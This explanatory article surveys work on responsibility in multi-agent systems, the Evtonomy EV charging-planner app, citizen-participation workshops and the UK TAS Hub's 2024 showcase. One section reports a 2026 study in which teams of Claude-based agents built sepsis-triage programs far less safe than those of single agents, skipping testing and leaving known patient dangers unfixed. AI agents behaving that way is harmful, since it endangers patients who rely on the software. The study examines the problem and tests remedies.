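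Dastani and Yazdanpanah make a similar criticism using the two cars. A building hides the pedestrian from the blue car, but the red car can see her and could warn blue. If red warns blue and both drive on, they share the responsibility. If red gives no warning and blue hits her, it would be unreasonable to hold blue responsible, since it could not have known she was there. The 1/(k + 1) score does not reflect this difference, the cars' goals or the traffic rules.

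In their 2022 paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues reply that they favour no particular form of responsibility and want to use different notions for different problems. This answers the objection as long as each score comes with a clear statement of the question it addresses. A court would still have to decide which notion applies, and that choice can change who is responsible. Karimian, Khan and Lesperance show in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* that responsibility for causing an outcome, responsibility for failing to prevent it and a combination of the two do not always pick out the same agents.

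### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Experiments on AI agents have since given evidence on the practical side of the agenda, how to assign tasks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both goals, so each team had to choose between safety and cost.

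The teams usually chose less safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

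Averaged across the models, the single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the team. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it endangered patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap, and only 4 points remained after the researchers allowed for them.

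That figure comes from a statistical analysis and doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. Another Claude model identified the behaviours by reading the transcripts. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but it knew how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its judgements. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

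The share of sepsis cases caught rose by an average of 26 percentage points when one programmer was named safety lead and given authority to change any file, though the effect was uneven for two of the models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification raised the share by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, and neither did having them review each other's work.

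These results support the case for giving a task to a particular agent that can do it, as forward-looking responsibility requires. They do not test the formal methods, because Srinivasan and colleagues studied how agents behave and did not calculate their degrees of responsibility or blame. The 1/(k + 1) formula would not have predicted the problem. If any one of the eight programmers could have fixed a dangerous fault and none did, each would score 1 for the failure, the same as an agent working alone.

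## Prototypes, work with citizens and the hub's public programme

The hub showcased the programme's work in London on 5 and 6 March 2024. The hub's schedule, *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), lists Stein and Enrico Gerding as chairs of the energy and environment session. Chairing a session did not require a post in the hub. Jack Stilgoe of University College London, which was not one of the hub's three universities, chaired the transport panel, and Alec Banks of DSTL, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, chaired the defence panel.

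The energy session had four talks. Michael Stead of Lancaster University was to speak on autonomous systems that use resources responsibly, Gisela Reyes-Cruz of Nottingham on a "citizen carbon budget", and Calum Imrie of York on protecting forests. The fourth speaker was Elnaz Shafipour, a Southampton researcher who had worked with Stein on Evtonomy, an app that plans charging stops for electric car drivers.

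### Who built Evtonomy and who paid

Evtonomy grew out of an April 2022 survey in which Shafipour, Stein and their colleagues asked 1,278 drivers about charging on long journeys. Over a third were unhappy with it. The researchers recruited drivers online, at rapid-charging stations and at an electric-car event, so the sample may not represent drivers in general. Stein (2023), in *Sebastian Stein's New Things Fund Blog*, credits the survey to the New Things Fund, a scheme run by the university's policy unit.

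Other grants supported the later work. In *Personalised electric vehicle charging stop planning through online estimators*, Shafipour, Stein and Ahipasaoglu (2024) acknowledge support from the New Things Fund, Stein's Turing fellowship and FEVER, the project on off-grid charging stations. UKRI's grant record, *Future Electric Vehicle Energy Networks supporting Renewables (FEVER)*, also lists a paper on the app among the project's publications. The hub gave Evtonomy a place at its showcase, but these records don't show that the hub paid for any of the work.

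Shafipour and Stein also founded a company around the app, so they had a commercial interest in the technology they were studying. *EVtonomy* (2023), a post by Stein's Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS) group, says the start-up scheme Future Worlds selected them for its 2023 cohort, which included a trip to Silicon Valley.

Early publicity described a more capable app than the later technical paper does. The University of Southampton's *New app to assist drivers of electric vehicles* (2022) says the app learns each driver's preferences. UKTN's trade-press article *Evtonomy founder* (2023) says the app, which had not yet launched, could estimate waiting times and adapt when a charging station was out of service. But *EVtonomy* (Augustin, Shafipour and Stein, 2024) describes a web app in which drivers state their preferences on a settings page, and it lists charger status and waiting times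 as possible future additions. The company may have had a fuller version than the one in the paper.

### How the app chooses a stop

The version in the paper weighs only time and money. The driver enters a destination and the battery's current charge, and the app looks for stations within range in a public registry of 25,801. It gives each station a score, where lower is better:

score = (weight on time × time) + (weight on cost × cost)

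Time includes both driving and charging. The weights run from 0 to 1 and reflect how much the driver cares about each.

Suppose time and cost are each scored from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Station A is slow but cheap, scoring 0.6 for time and 0.2 for cost, while Station B is fast but expensive, scoring 0.3 and 0.8. For a driver in a hurry, who weights time at 0.8 and cost at 0.2, A's total is 0.52 and B's is 0.40, so the app ranks B first. With the weights reversed, A's total is 0.28 and B's is 0.70, so the app ranks A first.

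The app also estimates the time and cost of the rest of the journey, based on the cheapest and fastest charging possible at later stops. It then continues the search from the most promising station, using a standard method called A*. The optimistic estimate helps the app avoid rejecting a good route too early.

Augustin and colleagues wrote their paper to accompany a conference demonstration. It explains how the app works but reports no tests.

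### Learning what a driver wants

Many drivers would struggle to put a number on how much they dislike waiting. The paper by Shafipour, Stein and Ahipasaoglu therefore presents a method that learns from the routes a driver picks how much weight they give to cost, time, restaurants and toilets.

The program starts with 100 random guesses about the driver's weights. For each journey it generates ten routes and shows the driver at least three, including the one it predicts the driver will like best. When the driver picks a route, the program checks which guesses would have predicted that choice or earlier ones. It replaces guesses that keep failing. About a fifth of the replacements are random, and the rest combine weights from successful guesses.

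The program's overall estimate is an average in which more successful guesses count for more. For example, if one guess puts the weight on cost at 0.6 and has predicted three choices, and another puts it at 0.2 and has predicted one, the estimate is (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.5.

Shafipour and colleagues tested the method on simulated drivers. They based the drivers' weights on the survey, in which people had ranked their reasons for choosing a charging station. A reason ranked second got a weight of 1/2, one ranked third got 1/3, and so on. The simulated cars crossed square grids with 20 or 80 charging stations. The method learned the weights from significantly fewer choices than three established methods did, and its error was lower than theirs from the second choice onwards.

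These error figures are hard to interpret. A driver with weights of 0.4 on cost and 0.2 on time would always choose the same routes as one with weights of 0.2 and 0.1. Drivers' choices can therefore show only the ratio between the weights, but the error measure also depends on their absolute size. A second measure, of how close the chosen route came to the best one, is also hard to interpret because it scores the best route with the driver's true weights but the chosen route with the program's estimated weights.

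The simulated drivers were also unrealistically consistent, because they always picked the route that best matched their weights. Real drivers may be distracted, or may want different things when they have children in the car. Shafipour and colleagues write that the method "effectively minimised cognitive load", but no real driver used it in these tests. They leave real-world trials to future work.

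A study of food aid, published in the proceedings of a workshop that Stein helped to organise, shows why such trials matter (Du, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025, *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2025*). Seoyeong Park and Munindar Singh designed a program that recommends food to households and uses messages to persuade them to accept substitutes. The program reduced waste in simulations, but when Park and Singh tested their assumptions about behaviour with real people, 63.7% accepted a substitute with a persuasive message and 62.5% without one, a difference that was not significant.

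Evtonomy could also cause queues if many people use it. If 50 drivers all prefer the cheapest charger, the app may send all of them there, and the wait could outweigh the savings. In 2022 the University of Southampton said that the app would help drivers use the charging network most efficiently and reduce the need for more stations. Neither paper tests that claim. To achieve these benefits, the app would probably need live information about queues, or prices and booking rules of the kind Stein studies elsewhere.

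### A paper on language models and citizens

Evtonomy is one application of a broader programme. Stein and Yazdanpanah argue in *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems* that multi-agent systems can help with social problems, such as balancing energy use against comfort in buildings, only if citizens can trust them.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could let people communicate with such systems in everyday language. CCAIS's *Towards Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a proposal by Zhaoxing Li, Stein and Yazdanpanah to build systems around these models. The proposed systems would be easy to interact with, support feedback in both directions, and let people take part while the system is running.

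In 2025 Stein and 20 co-authors returned to the subject in *Multiagent systems based on large language models: a citizen-centric perspective*. The University of Southampton lists this conference paper among the hub's outputs, but it seems to have come mainly from Stein's own group. Nineteen of the 21 authors appear on CCAIS's list of current and former members, and eight of the authors later cited it as their reference for the fellowship project. The hub's funding had also ended by 2025, though it could have paid for earlier work on the paper.

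### Asking people what they want from AI agents

Stein's group also asked people outside computing to imagine AI agents of their own. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) is a short paper about three workshops held in 2024 and 2025, and Stein is the last of its eight authors. The acknowledgements list Stein's fellowship, FEVER and Responsible AI UK, a national research programme, but not the hub, so the paper is better understood as later work by some of the same people than as a hub output.

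The first two workshops had eight and six participants, including students, priests, journalists, legal experts and retirees. After a short introduction to AI, they completed stories that began with an AI agent having done something extraordinary or awful overnight. They also built 14 rough models of agents from materials such as Lego, Play-Doh and magazine cuttings, and described how these agents might help or harm a community.

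The third workshop brought together 43 people from government, industry, AI research and non-governmental organisations. Working in five groups, they placed some of the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 to show when each agent might become possible. They also discussed whether the agents would work and what government and industry would have to provide.

This was probably the event on 30 January 2025 described in CCAIS's *Citizen-Centric Artificial Intelligence Systems Workshop 2025* (2025), since participants there also placed models from earlier workshops on a timeline. Stein introduced the day and sat on its closing panel. Many of the concerns went beyond the technology itself. For flying agents, people worried most about the infrastructure the agents would need. For fact-checking agents, they asked who would decide what counts as a fact. They also asked who would be at fault if someone's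 agent hurt another person, a question Yazdanpanah and Stein try to answer in their formal work.

The first of the 2026 paper's three lessons is that meaningful public involvement is difficult. Each workshop had new participants, which brought in more points of view, but the people who built models at the first workshop did not hear the experts discuss those models at the third. Schneiders and colleagues suggest keeping the same people involved from the first idea to a possible working system.

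The second lesson is that researchers and the public may mean different things by words such as "agent" or "artificial intelligence". The introductory talks gave everyone a common starting point, but they could also have steered participants towards the researchers' views. Schneiders and colleagues admit that they can't be fully objective about this and recommend that researchers watch for their own biases.

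The third lesson is that an imaginative model is hard to turn into a working system. Schneiders and colleagues propose following up each idea with feasibility studies, prototypes and further feedback.

Evtonomy's 2022 survey offered drivers 17 possible reasons for choosing a charging station, including safety, baby-changing facilities and provision for drivers with accessibility needs. The simulations used four of these reasons, and the app described in the 2024 demonstration paper used two, time and cost. Its routes therefore did not account for accessibility needs, even if drivers had raised them in the survey.

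Public involvement can also make a project look more democratic than it is. Schneiders and colleagues call this "participation washing" and cite *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Mona Sloane and colleagues. The workshops Schneiders and colleagues ran don't fully answer this concern, because participants produced ideas and criticisms, but the workshop paper describes no system that changed as a result and no decision that participants could block. Long-term involvement would help only if participants also had some power over what the researchers built.

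The workshops are still useful for finding problems early. A question such as who decides what counts as a fact might never come up in a technical test. But 14 volunteers can't show how common a concern is among the public, and experts' guesses about feasibility are not tests of a working system.

### Art, exhibitions and policy

The hub's public work went well beyond Stein's subjects. It made the podcast *Living With AI*, held a defence conference with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in 2021 and responded to a call for evidence on automated mobility. It also supported *Cat Royale*, an artwork by the group Blast Theory in which a robot arm played with cats.

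Matt Adams of Blast Theory spoke in the 2024 showcase's session on culture and the creative industries. The TAS Hub described the creative programme as "showcasing unusual and provocative deployments of robots". The culture session ran at the same time as the energy session, which Stein chaired and which is the only one where the schedule lists him.

Visitors could also see 26 exhibition booths. One was about Kaspar, a robot that helps children with autism learn about cause and effect. At others, visitors could see work on robotic wheelchairs or drone swarms, or hear a jazz quartet of one human musician and three AI performers.

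The policy sessions were aimed at people with more direct influence. Speakers included officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the Military Aviation Authority and the Law Commission, which advises the government on changes to the law. Their participation shows that the hub could bring researchers and officials together, but it doesn't show that officials changed any rules as a result.

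Michael Boniface, the hub's impact director, went further in his introduction to the showcase, crediting the programme with showing that autonomous systems can improve people's lives, help more of them take part in society and benefit the economy. Some projects may have done this on a small scale, but a list of talks and exhibits does not show an effect on society or the economy. Attendance figures would show how many people the hub reached, but not what they learned.

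Showing that the hub had improved public trust would be harder still. Its aim was for people to trust systems that deserve it, so a general rise in trust would not show that it had succeeded. A friendly robot at an exhibition might make visitors more willing to rely on robots that often fail. A better test would be to show visitors reliable and unreliable systems before and after an event, and measure whether they became better at telling them apart.

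### Responsible AI UK

Some of this work continued through Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), which brings together researchers from all four UK nations. It runs a skills programme and funds research on how AI can benefit people and society. Schneiders lists RAI UK's grant at £26.8 million, nearly twice his figure for the hub. A November 2025 RAI UK report draws on findings from the hub's programme.

The hub also influenced at least one later project. A team funded by RAI UK says that the hub inspired their approach to responsible research and innovation, the practice of considering a project's effects on society throughout the research. The team says that the hub built this practice into the core of its activities, and that they have tried to do the same.

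Stein's group, CCAIS, says in its *Written evidence submitted by The Citizen-Centric AI Systems Team* that it collaborates closely with RAI UK. Sarah Kiden, who led the work on the citizens' models, is a research fellow in both, and RAI UK helped to fund the 2026 paper. These links don't show that Stein helps to lead RAI UK.
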